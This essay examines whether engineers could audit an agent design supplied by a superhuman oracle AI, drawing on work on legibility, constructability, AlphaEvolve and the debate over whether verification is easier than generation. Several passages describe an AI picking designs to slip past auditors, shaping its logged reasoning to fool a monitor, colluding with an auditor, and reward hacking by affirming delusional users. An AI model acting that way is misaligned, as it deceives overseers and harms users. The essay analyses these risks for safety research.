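# Requiring human-legible agent designs from a superhuman AI, and what it costs in capability

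## What would it mean to demand a legible design from a superhuman AI?

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI that only answers questions. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), the standard academic treatment, examines various ways of controlling an oracle and concludes that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous.

Suppose an organisation, the holder, controls an oracle far more able than any person and decides which of its answers to use. The holder wants an agent, which is an AI system that pursues goals by acting, without step-by-step instruction. It asks the oracle to design one, on the condition that the holder will build only what its own engineers can read and check. The engineers will audit the design, which means examining it for flaws and hidden behaviour before anyone uses it. "Design" means everything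 the oracle hands over from which someone could build the agent. That could be code, an architecture, a training recipe, data, or trained weights, which are the numbers a neural network acquires in training and which determine its behaviour.

Suppose the holder runs a research laboratory and wants an agent for an ordinary job, managing its experiments and purchasing. The agent would decide which experiment runs next on which instrument, order reagents and equipment, pay suppliers, and change the plan as results come in. The holder has six engineers to spare for three months. A poor design might waste the budget, which people would notice. With a worse design, the agent might work well for a year while buying materials that nobody in the laboratory had asked for, or skipping contamination checks to get results faster.

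### Why ask for an agent, and why worry about the answer

The oracle could just advise the laboratory, which would probably be enough for many decisions, but advice is slow. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) objected that an AI that only gives advice keeps humans in the loop, and that someone with a faster system may overtake its owner. A system administrator, commenting under Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), described the same pressure to reduce human involvement in ordinary office work. The administrator writes a script that answers a question and, once it answers reliably, lets it act with as little human input as possible.

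One way to turn an oracle into an agent needs no new design. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and donor to AI safety work, discussed it by email (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). They considered a short imaginary program that turns the user's request into a scoring function and predicts the outcome of each possible action from a fixed body of data. Its last line reports the highest-scoring action to the user. Tallinn asked whether it would be trivial to add a "master" loop that used the predictor to pursue a goal directly. Karnofsky answered, "Probably though not definitely."

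For the laboratory, such a loop might be a page of code that the six engineers could read in a morning. They would learn almost nothing from it, because the prediction function makes all the decisions, and that was the component that worried Tallinn. To be meaningful, the holder's condition has to cover every part of the agent that makes decisions, including the prediction function.

People have long disputed whether the holder has reason to distrust the oracle. Karnofsky thought the danger was overstated. In the part of his critique that a forum user reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), he described what he called "tool" AI, modeled on Google Maps. The software scores routes and displays the best one. It has no goals of its own, so it has no reason to trick anybody. He expected a very capable tool to give transparent views into its reasoning and to let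 people test a utility function (a numerical statement of what an agent should pursue) before they plugged it into an agent, which is quite close to the holder's plan.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute Karnofsky was criticising, had taken the opposing view four years earlier. *Dreams of Friendliness* argues that a system that finds superhuman answers has to choose what to learn, how to think, and which of countless possible answers to give, so something inside it is optimising very hard, whether or not anyone calls that a goal.

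The decision to audit depends little on this dispute. Karnofsky himself allowed that a tool could misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, and the chance of a misread request for a laboratory agent is reason enough to inspect the design before building it. The dispute does affect how thorough the audit has to be. Ordinary review and testing should find a good share of accidental mistakes, since the oracle isn't trying to hide them. Those checks may not be enough if the oracle has aims of its own and picks a design because it will get past the engineers.

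There is also a milder case between these two. If developers trained the oracle on answers that evaluators approved of, it may aim for approval, which is slightly different from being right, and training would not have penalized a flaw that evaluators reliably miss. This requires no hostility, and the holder may be unable to tell from the answers which kind of oracle it has.

Chess offers a small model of the holder's position, since chess programs already far outplay any human. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, propose giving a player an adviser much stronger than the player. Chance decides whether the adviser wants the player to win or to lose. The player knows the odds but not the outcome, and the odds are bad enough that ignoring all advice beats following all of it. The experiment would test whether the player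 can do better than ignoring it, perhaps by following only the advice he or she understands. If that turned out to be the best strategy, they suggest, comprehensibility might be the key to handling much more general oracles. They would also look at how high the chance of a friendly adviser must be before the player listens at all. A threshold of 40% would be more worrying than one of 20%.

The proposal also raises two difficulties that apply to designs. The hostile adviser cannot suggest obvious blunders, since the player would stop listening. It has to steer towards positions where a bad move looks good to a human, so it needs to understand both chess and human players. The strongest move sometimes looks bizarre, so the friendly adviser may have to recommend one that looks strong to the player instead. Explaining the stronger move would not solve this, because a hostile adviser can say anything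 that a friendly one can.

### Early versions of the demand

People considered using an oracle to help build other AI systems well before the argument over tools. In a 2005 mailing-list exchange, one participant warned that if an oracle became public, some fool would soon ask it how to build a seed AI (one that improves itself) to serve their own goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom replied in *Re: Passive AI* that unwise people might ask dangerous questions, but that without an oracle they would presumably build something unsafe directly. He added that a wise person could ask it how to develop more ambitious AI, and could start with questions whose answers would make the later steps safer.

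In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky objects that an oracle able to supply the code of an AI that never acts wrongly would already have to contain a full solution to the problem of making AI safe, so asking it would save no work. The objection is strong against that request but weaker against the holder's, which asks only for an agent to run a laboratory. It also conflates knowing what people want with caring about it. A very able oracle might know what the laboratory's director would count as a good agent and still supply something else, which the audit is meant to catch.

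In the comments on *A taxonomy of Oracle AIs* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a forum post that classified the proposals of the time, one reader asked how things might change with "an automatic, detailed rationale for everything the Oracle said". Another replied that an oracle asked for a microbe that produces healthy bacon could supply a genome and a document on how well the microbe makes bacon. The document might be accurate but leave out what else the microbe does. The oracle could instead list every design it had considered, with its reasons for rejecting each, but that would be far more than people could check.

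The first reader then proposed an independent auditor. The oracle's architecture would log all of its reasoning, and separate software outside the oracle's control would read the logs and answer questions about them at any level of detail. The first reader thought the software might not need to be very intelligent. The other reader doubted this, because the oracle could fool a simple auditor by choosing its reasoning for the logs it would leave, and a clever auditor might cooperate with the oracle. The first reader replied that deception takes a larger search than honesty, so the auditor could watch for extra electricity use and heat. This reply seems weak, because detecting the extra computation requires knowing how much an honest answer needs, and nobody knows that for a question only the oracle can answer.

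Karnofsky's critique appeared two months later. Yudkowsky's long response, *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), argued among other things that requiring "understandable" plans would cause other problems.

The holder's request appears almost word for word a decade later in *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?* (Barstad, 2022), which imagines asking a confined and untrusted AI for the source code of a safe one, in whatever form is easiest to verify. Barstad notes that the reply would look helpful whether or not the AI had done what was asked. But some requests are harder to fake than others, and a proof of a mathematical conjecture is very hard to fake. One can also ask for a narrow program that produces answers of a certain kind, test it against known data, and avoid relying on a single answer from the oracle. It is not obvious how hard a laboratory agent would be to fake. Parts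 of it, such as a spending limit, seem almost as hard to fake as a proof, while a judgement about which experiment deserves the budget seems much easier.

### Three demands that are easy to confuse

"We will build only what we understand" could mean several things. It could require a legible design, meaning one that the engineers can reliably tell from a flawed one. It could require a faithful explanation of the design, meaning one that describes what actually produces the agent's behaviour and doesn't merely sound right. Or it could require an interpretable agent, meaning one that people can look inside while it works to see what it is doing and why.

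A legible design is different from a faithful explanation of a design. Suppose the laboratory agent approves purchases using a page of code that caps the size of each order and refuses any supplier missing from a list. The engineers can check that page without knowing why the oracle wrote it that way, much as a mathematician can check a proof without knowing how anyone found it. Now suppose the rule is instead a formula with forty thousand terms, and the oracle attaches a true description of every term. Even with this faithful explanation, the engineers may have no idea whether the rule is safe.

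*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes explainability from legibility. Explainability gives an account of a model's reasoning, whether or not that reasoning is correct, while legibility lets someone verify the result without considering how the model reached it. The paper adds, "It is possible to have either without the other".

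Interpretability concerns whether people can understand the agent after it is built. The design might be a short training recipe that all six engineers understand completely but that produces a neural network none of them can read. Or the agent might keep a daily record of its plans that anyone in the laboratory can easily follow, even though nobody has ever checked the code that writes the record.

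The early proposals called for different things. A rationale with every answer is an explanation. An auditor that reads the oracle's logs provides interpretability of the oracle but does not examine the agent. Barstad's code in its most verifiable form is a legible design. The holder's condition also calls for a legible design, because the audit takes place before the agent exists. An explanation can still help by showing the engineers where to look. If they check each claim themselves, a false explanation wastes some of their time, but if they take its claims on trust, it can lead them to miss a flaw.

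### Legibility as a relation between a design and a checker

Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, give a definition precise enough to use. They borrow it from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a powerful "prover" tries to convince a weaker "verifier". Write π(x) for the prover's solution to a problem x. Let correct(x, π(x)) be 1 if the solution is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let v(x, π(x)) be the verifier's verdict, with 1 for acceptance. H is the family of models to which the prover belongs. Two conditions must hold:

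- **Completeness:** for every problem x, correct(x, π(x)) = v(x, π(x)) = 1. The helpful prover produces correct work, and the verifier accepts it.
- **Soundness:** for every prover π′ in H and every problem x, if correct(x, π′(x)) = 0, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0. No prover of the same family can get wrong work accepted.

For the laboratory, x is the request for an agent, the prover is the oracle, and the verifier is the team of six. The team needs both soundness and completeness. If the engineers rejected every design, they would have perfect soundness but never get an agent, and if they accepted every design, they would never turn away a good one but would also accept bad ones. Completeness also requires the oracle to be able to find a design that is both good and checkable by these particular people, and there is no guarantee that one exists.

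Soundness is the harder condition because it must hold for "every prover π′ in H". The engineers have to catch the most convincing bad design that any system of the oracle's kind could produce, not just the mistakes the oracle happens to make. Kirchner and colleagues consider perfection unrealistic for both people and neural networks. In practice they ask only that the helpful prover usually be right and usually win acceptance, and that the verifier seldom fall for wrong answers produced with a limited amount of optimisation. The holder can adopt the same weaker standard, but an oracle with bad aims would have no reason to stay within that limit.

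The function called "correct" is also hard to define for laboratory agents. Kirchner and colleagues worked with grade-school mathematics, where answers can be checked against a key, but no such key exists for these agents. The holder instead needs a specification, a precise statement of what the agent must and must not do, and has to write it or at least be able to judge it. A commenter on Barstad's post wrote that finding the right specification is among the biggest challenges in formal verification, and seems harder than most tasks to delegate to an untrusted AI.

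A design can be tidy without being legible in this sense. Code with short functions and helpful comments can still fail soundness if a flawed version would look just as neat, while an ugly design might pass if it came with a proof that a simple, trusted program could check. Legibility also depends on who judges the design and how long they have. The human judges in Kirchner and colleagues' study worked under a time limit, which the paper describes as only one of many ways to measure legibility. A design that six engineers can audit in three months may be too much for one engineer with an afternoon. The holder can therefore make the same design more legible by hiring better engineers or giving them more time. If the oracle becomes twice as able and the engineers stay as they are, the design becomes less legible, because the engineers must now tell it apart from better forgeries.

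## What would the design consist of, and which parts could a person read?

The oracle could answer the holder's request with several kinds of design. It could write the laboratory agent as ordinary program code. It could split the job among many narrow modules, some of them small neural networks, and join them with code. It could write plain English instructions for a large language model (a neural network trained on a great deal of text) that the laboratory already has. It could supply a training recipe, a short program plus data that the engineers would use to train a new network. Or it could hand over a finished network as a file of trained weights. A real design would probably mix these, and the six engineers would understand some of them much better than others.

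With ordinary code, the engineers can in principle learn everything the agent may do. They can find the line that rejects an unlisted supplier and follow what happens when a contamination check fails. The code usually won't show why its numbers have the values they do, for example why the agent reorders a solvent at 37 litres and not at 50. The engineers can also easily miss what happens when two sensible rules apply at once, and a clever programmer can hide a flaw in code that looks fine.

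In a modular design, one small network might estimate delivery times, another might read microscope images, and plain code would pass the results along. The engineers may not know how the delivery network arrives at an estimate, but they can see that it returns only a number of days, so it can't place an order itself. It can still cause a bad order by estimating nine weeks for something that takes two, and the engineers would have to work out how such errors add up across the modules.

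Written instructions are the easiest part of the design to read. An engineer can confirm in a minute that they include a rule against skipping a contamination check. The engineer then knows what the designer asked of the model, but not what the model does when the instructions are ambiguous or don't cover a situation, because that depends on weights that someone else trained.

### A readable recipe for an unreadable network

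Suppose the oracle sends a training program of 300 lines. The program sets up a network with a few billion random weights and loads ten years of the laboratory's records. For each past experiment, the network predicts how useful the experiment would be. The program compares the prediction with the rating the laboratory's director gave afterwards, and adjusts every weight slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this many millions of times and saves the result. The engineers could read the 300 lines in an hour or two, and they would then know what data went in, what the program rewarded and when it stopped.

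The engineers would still not know what the network had learned. Perhaps the laboratory's best scientist always used the same instrument, so experiments on that instrument earned high ratings. A network could then score well by favouring the instrument, whatever the experiment. This rule would exist only in the network's weights, spread over a very large number of them. The network would probably pass a test on old records, because those records contain the same pattern. The engineers might therefore reliably catch any flaw in the training program but be unable to tell a good network from a bad one.

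*MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described the same gap in the machine learning of the time. A deep learning system could have a surprisingly compact specification, yet contain megabytes of opaque numbers after training on gigabytes of data.

The recipe is still more useful to the holder than the finished weights. If the engineers run it themselves, on records they chose, the oracle doesn't pick the weights. If they receive only the finished weights, they have to trust the oracle's account of how it produced them. They can test the network, interpretability tools may reveal something of how it works, and some researchers train networks to be easier to interpret. Reading the weights themselves would teach a person nothing about purchasing, and at one number a second it would take about 950 years for a thirty-billion-parameter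 language model.

### Constructability

In 2024 Segerie and Gédéon proposed doing without the large network, using a method they call constructability, or "AI safety via pull request". A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that others review before anyone merges it. Ordinary training adjusts all the weights slightly after every error. Under constructability, a language model would instead propose a change to the agent's source code. People and other models would review the change, test it, and accept or reject it. Engineers could later trace a bad purchase back to the change that allowed it.

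The arrangement is close to the holder's. A very capable coding AI, which is an opaque network, stays in a laboratory and writes code, and only audited code leaves. Segerie and Gédéon don't ask for a proof that the code is safe, because they expect writing transparent code to be orders of magnitude easier than proving things about it. They rely instead on reviews, simulations and very heavy testing. They point to the database program SQLite as an example to follow, which has 590 lines of tests for every line of code. Where plain code is too hard to write, they would allow small networks with narrow jobs.

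They expected readers to object that this surely won't work, and offered some precedents. Before 2020, the chess program Stockfish was far stronger than any human and used no deep learning. An automatic system tested each proposed change to its code. Between versions 1 and 10, its Elo rating rose from 2748 to 3528, while the program stayed at about 14,000 lines. With that 780-point gap, the newer version should score about 99 out of 100 against the older one, so a program can become much stronger without becoming much longer. But chess has fixed rules and a clear score, and in 2020 Stockfish's developers added a neural network because the program played better with it.

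Eureka, another of their precedents, uses a language model to write reward functions, the short programs that score a robot's movements during training. An earlier team spent two hours writing one by hand to teach a simulated robot a backflip, and the result was less elegant than a backflip learned from about 900 human judgements. Eureka's functions outperform those of human experts and are still short. But a reward function is only part of a training recipe, and the robot's movements still come from a trained network. Eureka is therefore evidence that AI can write good, readable training recipes, but constructability requires more than that.

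Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, comes closer. A language model writes its new skills as small functions that people can read. Segerie and Gédéon would have people check all of these functions before the agent runs and delete skills such as fighting humans. They would also stop the agent from learning anything afterwards.

The whole proposal depends on whether general, human-like ability requires large, densely connected networks or whether something more modular can achieve it, a question Segerie and Gédéon call "non-connectionism scalability". They ask whether anyone could write a plain program that beats AlphaZero, DeepMind's network for board games, or matches GPT-2, an early language model. People have failed at this sort of thing, but they program slowly. IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, took about 100 person-years. Segerie and Gédéon cite a forecast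 that the developer of a leading model in 2030 could run enough copies to do 1.8 million years of human work, which they consider roughly comparable to the effort behind Google's entire codebase. They also note that researchers have extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

Segerie and Gédéon estimate how long a general program might be. Somebody who learned one new concept every minute for twenty years would know about 10 million concepts. At ten lines of code each, the program would be 100 million lines long, roughly the size of Apple's macOS. The estimate assumes that ability breaks down into concepts that fit in ten lines, which is more or less the point in dispute. They concede that writing a better Go player than AlphaZero from scratch might be far harder than writing all of Google's code.

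They built a small prototype to test whether a recogniser could work if it was assembled from parts a person can inspect. It had to identify one class of flower from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They divided the flower into head, leaf and stem, and the head into petals and disk. They trained tiny networks to recognise the parts from cut-outs on a black background, and others to combine them. The leaf and stem detectors had 960 parameters each and were right about 90% of the time. The network that combined petals and disk into a flower head had 25 parameters and was right 85% of the time.

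The complete system classified 76% of images correctly, on a set where guessing would give 50%. An ordinary network with three layers and 1,000 parameters managed 92%. The assembled version made three times as many errors and wasn't smaller, since its leaf and stem detectors alone had nearly twice as many parameters as the ordinary network. It did have some of the hoped-for advantages. When the disk detector failed on an image, Segerie and Gédéon could see which part had gone wrong. They could also swap in a petal detector trained separately on slightly different data, without a noticeable loss of accuracy. They had wanted AI models to sort the cut-out pieces, but the models were too unreliable, so they sorted the pieces by hand. This was a first attempt with one flower, so it can't settle how large the gap in accuracy has to be.

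Segerie and Gédéon adopt the working hypothesis that one can neglect "deep deception", roughly an AI concealing its aims well enough to get past ordinary checks. They think people overestimate this danger, and the only way they know to rule it out for a general superhuman system is formal proof inside giant simulations. The assumption seems fairly reasonable for the coder they have in mind, which would match a very good human programmer but not the best. The holder's oracle is far more capable than that. Without the assumption, reviewers would have to look for flaws that the coder had designed to get past them, and the same coder would have written the explanation attached to each pull request.

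### Code and instructions that AI has written since

AI systems have since written a good deal of readable code, some of it in heavy use. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve starts from a working program and a function that scores programs. Language models propose changes, the system runs and scores each altered program, and the better ones become material for the next round. *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the white paper on the system, describes a result that the holder would be very glad to get. It is a rule for assigning computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would use, and *m* the share of its free memory. The rule gives the machine this score, and higher is better:

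−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

A reader with some school algebra can work out which machines the rule scores highly. *m*/*c* + *c*/*m* is smallest when *c* and *m* are equal, so a machine scores higher if the job would use up its processor and memory at the same pace. *c* + *m* is smaller when the machine has plenty of both to spare, which also raises the score. A job that takes half of each scores −3, while one that takes 90% of the processor and 10% of the memory scores about −10. This makes sense, because a machine that has run out of one resource can't take more jobs, even if it has plenty of the other.

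The function is seven lines long and recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that it had been in production for more than a year. Google chose it over deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a network by trial and error, because it performed better and engineers could read and debug it, so in this case legibility didn't reduce performance. The function is also easier to trust because it only ranks machines that the scheduler has already found able to run the job. A bad score can waste capacity but can't send a job to an unsuitable machine. By mid-2026 any customer of Google's cloud service could run AlphaEvolve on their own code, according to InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026).

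Other programs from the same system are harder to follow. AlphaEvolve made 15 successive changes to a search program to find faster ways of multiplying matrices. The new version adds random noise in several places, sometimes replaces values at random, and raises and lowers a threshold in cycles of 2,000 steps. A competent programmer can say what each line does, but probably not why this combination works. That hardly matters for matrices, because anyone can check the multiplication method the program finds. The engineers have no such check on a laboratory agent's decisions, so they would need to understand the program itself.

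People could ask the AI for simpler code and accept a somewhat lower score. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026), researchers had AlphaEvolve write Python functions that predict how people and language models play repeated rock-paper-scissors. They analyzed the simplest programs that fit the data well rather than the best-fitting ones. They treat these programs as hypotheses about the players and don't claim that anyone decides that way.

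Segerie and Gédéon hoped that code would not balloon as an AI kept improving it. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from 121 runs of systems like AlphaEvolve on 16 tasks. The best program typically ended about a third longer than it began on mathematical tasks, and hardly grew on competitive programming tasks. Each run lasted only 100 rounds, so this is weak evidence about what would happen over years of pull requests.

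The count of numeric constants in the mathematical programs grew faster, by about 70%, and tuning them was the most common kind of edit. Pelleriti and colleagues also took programs from the middle of runs and adjusted only their constants. In 13 of the 15 comparisons, the adjusted program matched or beat the best program of the whole run. Tuned constants are a small version of the problem with weights, because an engineer can understand what a line of code does without knowing why the number in it is 0.37.

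About 30% of the lines added during these runs were exact copies of lines the system had earlier deleted. Engineers who reviewed every pull request, as constructability requires, would spend much of their time on code they had already seen. Reading only the finished program would take less time, but they would not see the history of changes.

Some projects have AI write entire agents. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024), a language model works from an archive of earlier agents, describes an idea for a new one, writes it as code, reviews it twice for novelty, and tests it. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues had a coding agent rewrite its own Python code. After 80 rounds, its score on SWE-bench, a test made of real software problems, had risen from 20% to 50%. The agent made the kind of improvements a human programmer might make. It gained a tool for viewing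 part of a file instead of opening the whole file, and it began to try a problem several times and have a model choose the best attempt. An archive keeps every version for review.

All this readable code surrounds a fixed language model, where most of the reasoning happens. When Zhang and colleagues ran the finished code with other models, it solved 33% of the problems with OpenAI's o3-mini and 59.5% with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though an engineer reading the code would have seen the same design both times. The disagreement about large networks is therefore roughly where it was in 2024. AI has written excellent, readable code for narrow problems that can be scored automatically, but these agents' general ability still comes from a network that nobody can read.

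Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could also make an agent's logic more complex and harder to interpret. Later systems edit themselves more freely. Hyperagents can change the procedure they use to make changes, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while it works. If the laboratory agent modified itself in these ways, the audit would cover only its original version. The engineers would have to forbid self-modification or repeat the audit after every change.

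*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) reports the clearest experiment on written instructions. It compares two ways of making a language model score higher on tasks with deliberately faulty scoring rules. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. A method called GEPA keeps the weights fixed and has a second model repeatedly rewrite the first model's instructions based on its answers and scores. In one task, the scoring rule rewarded the model for agreeing with delusional ideas, but only when the user's history showed uncritical trust in AI.

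Both GEPA and reinforcement learning can find the trick. GEPA's rewritten instructions usually spell it out, telling the model to check how trusting the user is and answer accordingly. Models trained by reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning. Engineers can usually find the trick by reading GEPA's instructions, and deleting the offending sentences reduced the bad behaviour while keeping the legitimate improvements.

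The convenience has limits. In two of the three tasks, no set of instructions fully matched the score from reinforcement learning. In most of the runs, Biddulph and Carroll had explicitly told the second model to look for such tricks, and it had no reason to hide them, whereas an oracle might. Instructions can also omit anything the model already does. In an early version of another task, the model was supposed to criticise its own answers but rarely did so regardless of its instructions, so the optimised instructions could leave out self-criticism. Similarly, a model with a habit of overordering could run the laboratory's purchasing under instructions that never mention quantity.

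### How much could six engineers read?

The labour of auditing the 100 million lines can be estimated from how fast people review code. A large case study of code reviews, published by the software-engineering site CMCrossroads, found that reviewers became less effective as the amount of code under review grew. It recommends reading about 200 lines at a time, and at most 400, at under 500 lines an hour. Guides to formal inspection usually advise about 200 lines an hour or fewer.

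Reading 100 million lines at 200 lines an hour would take 500,000 hours. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 250 person-years, or about 42 years for the holder's six engineers. At the upper limit of 500 lines an hour, it would take 100 person-years. A large company could finish in a year at the slower rate by assigning 250 engineers, but each would have read only 0.4% of the program, and they could all miss a flaw that depended on two distant parts.

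The six engineers have about 3,000 hours in three months, enough to read 600,000 lines once if they did nothing else. One reading is not much, because even at the recommended pace individual reviewers tend to find only somewhat more than half of the defects in code, and those are ordinary mistakes that nobody tried to hide. A program the length of the old Stockfish would take 70 hours to read, so the engineers could read it many times. A laboratory agent made of purchasing rules and schedules might well be that short, but one that had to decide in plain code which experiment to fund could be far longer, if anyone could write it at all.

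Heavy testing would not remove the load, because at SQLite's ratio of tests to code, a 14,000-line program would come with more than 8 million lines of tests, far more than the engineers could read. They would have to write the tests themselves, generate them with another tool they trusted, or accept the oracle's tests of its own work.

### Asking for something smaller

If the design is too long to read, the holder could ask for a shorter one. Drexler's report works out a version of this idea for systems that people can't read at all. He assumes an AI that is good at improving other AI systems and whose own workings are effectively opaque. Its operators can ask it to make a system smarter. They can equally ask it to make a system smaller, provided that the system still passes certain tests. In his notation:

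Improve(initial-AI, initial-AI, metric(tasks, min-MDL)) → MDL-distilled-AI

The first term is the AI that does the work, the second is the system it works on (here a copy of itself), and the third is the standard for success. MDL stands for minimum description length, so the aim is the most compact system that can still do the tasks. The tasks test whether the system can learn a wide range of subjects from a teacher. The result should be an excellent learner that knows very little. Compression should tend to remove vocabulary, history and specific plans about the outside world, because they take up space without helping the system learn in general.

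The developers would then train separate copies of this learner on narrow subjects, using material they had audited, and join the resulting specialists into a larger system. In the laboratory, one specialist might be trained on suppliers and prices and another on the instruments. Each could start every task from the same saved state, so that it carried nothing over from the previous task.

The method doesn't require anyone to read the specialists. Drexler argues that it limits what a system knows regardless of how the system represents it, and that needlessly complex structures "need not be understood to be discarded". Unlike a legible design, this wouldn't let the engineers say how the purchasing specialist reached a decision, but it would give them some grounds for saying what the specialist didn't know. An agent that has never learned about the laboratory's inspections would find it hard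 to plan around them. Drexler accepts that it may be very difficult to judge how much a system could infer from what it has learned.

The method also depends on honest compression. Drexler considers the objection that an adversarial system might embed its plans in structures that the tasks require, and replies that a capable enough process could presumably replace them with new, compact ones. This does little to answer the objection if the oracle does the compressing. He suggests restarting from an earlier version that caused no problems, and he assumes that developers can set up these controls before any system becomes adversarial. He also says that the techniques cannot ensure safety by themselves, because people could combine harmless specialists into a system with effectively unconstrained abilities.

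If engineers intend to read the design, the holder should probably ask for the version that takes the fewest hours to check, even if it is several times longer than the shortest one. A programmer who has to save every character will make the same few lines serve five purposes, and those lines are harder to follow than a longer program that handles each purpose separately.

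## Is checking a design easier than inventing it?

Even if the design is short enough for the six engineers to read every line, they still have to judge whether the agent would be good for the laboratory, and none of them could have invented the design. The holder is betting that judging a design takes much less ability than producing one. This is plainly true of some tasks, such as sudoku, where most people can check a finished puzzle in a few minutes, even if they could never have solved it. Alignment researchers disagree sharply about whether it is also true of a superhuman AI's work.

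### The case that people cannot check

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, contains the best-known argument that checking a design isn't easier than inventing it. The argument begins in item 28 with how an AI searches for options. An AI smarter than people in some domain considers options they never think of. They can't go through all of those options or see everything that would follow from the one it picks. The oracle might compare a billion ways of running the laboratory's purchasing, and the engineers would see only the one it chose.

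Yudkowsky argues in item 29 that an AI's output has its real effects only after it passes through the world, which is huge and only partly known to people. A rule for ordering reagents may look sensible and still do harm because of how suppliers, customs officers and tired technicians respond to it. He thinks people can't discover this by inspecting the rule.

In item 30, Yudkowsky argues that to do something useful that people can't already do, an AI must know things about the world that they don't. At the least, it must know that a given series of actions leads to the result they want. He infers that people could not work out all the results of those actions from their own knowledge. He adds that an AI whose plans people could fully understand in advance would be much weaker than humans in that domain, since people can't guarantee that they fully understand the plans of even an equally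 clever person who is trying to fool them.

In item 36, Yudkowsky gives the example of an air conditioner. A thirteenth-century reader shown a correct design could not tell from it why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws that nobody knew at the time. A good metalworker could perhaps have checked every pipe against the drawing. But he would not have known that a gas heats up when compressed and cools as it expands, and he could not have told a machine filled with a harmless gas from one filled with ammonia, which can kill if it leaks. Yudkowsky uses the example mainly to make a point about human minds, which he thinks people understand very poorly. He allows that a superintelligence might not be able to beat a person at something as simple as tic-tac-toe.

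Yudkowsky concludes that no output of such an AI is both checkable by humans and "pivotal", his word for an act strong enough to stop everybody else from building an AI that destroys the world. An agent that runs one laboratory is nowhere near pivotal, so his conclusion doesn't strictly cover it, and he would probably call it safe but useless. The steps of his argument still apply in a weaker form, because the effects of the agent's orders depend on a world that the engineers only partly understand.

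The inference in item 30 seems hasty. People who could not find a plan may still be able to confirm that it works, as with the sudoku. In that argument, checking a design also means predicting its every effect, which engineers rarely do. Someone who approves a bridge doesn't know which lorries will cross it, only that nothing under the weight limit should bring it down. Similarly, if every payment has to go through a few lines of code that block spending above $20,000 a month, the engineers can be confident of the limit without knowing what the agent will buy.

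But the engineers can't set a limit on a danger they haven't thought of. In the air conditioner example, the metalworker would have looked for sharp edges and hot surfaces, but he would have had no reason to look for ammonia.

### The reply from ordinary research

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees with much of Yudkowsky's list, including that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately disempowering humanity. He calls Yudkowsky's claim about checking "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He thinks it fits badly with practical experience in research and development, where he says verification is much easier than generation in virtually every domain.

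He says little more on this point. He notes that he mostly states his disagreements without arguing for them, and that this one isn't part of his central hopes for alignment. But another of his disagreements gives it some support. He doubts that any single act has to be pivotal, because AI systems could reduce the danger through many contributions, such as better alignment research and convincing demonstrations of the risk. People would then check a long series of modest results, each fairly close to what they already knew. A thirteenth-century reader might have come to understand the air conditioner this way, through a few hundred experiments with pumps, thermometers and sealed vessels. The six engineers have three months, which may not be enough time to learn this way.

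The AI researcher Jason Wei makes the general case that checking can be easier than inventing in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). For example, a team of engineers needs years to write the code for a website like Instagram, but checking whether the site works takes very little time. That check doesn't cover everything, because a visitor can see that the photographs load but not whether the company stores passwords in a form that any thief could read. Similarly, the laboratory's director couldn't tell from a year of smooth deliveries whether the design had a hidden flaw.

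### Problems that are easy to check

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks the rule comes from looking at an unrepresentative set of problems. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), a short post by Wentworth, traces the intuition to the question in computer science of whether P equals NP. P is roughly the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP the class for which it can quickly check a proposed solution. Most experts believe that the two differ, so that some problems are easy to check but hard to solve. Wentworth objects that NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. The belief therefore amounts to the much weaker claim that checking is easier than solving among problems where checking is easy.

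Checking a design can be harder than inventing it. For example, it is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a single word. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop.

A commenter on Christiano's side replied that this shows only that borderline cases are hard. If you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and get one barely over that, you can ask for a taller one. You can also reject a program that is supposed to stop if its behaviour depends on an unsolved question in logic. The holder can reject designs in the same way, which is the best feature of the plan. The engineers don't have to judge every possible design because they can refuse any that isn't clearly sound, although they may then have to settle for a less capable agent.

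A defender of the post replied that sending designs back works less well against an adversary, who will look for a flawed design that seems clearly sound. The defender also questioned the everyday examples, arguing that reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one partly because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake. If missing one carried the death penalty, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. The defender added that writing secure software is easier than verifying that someone else's software is secure.

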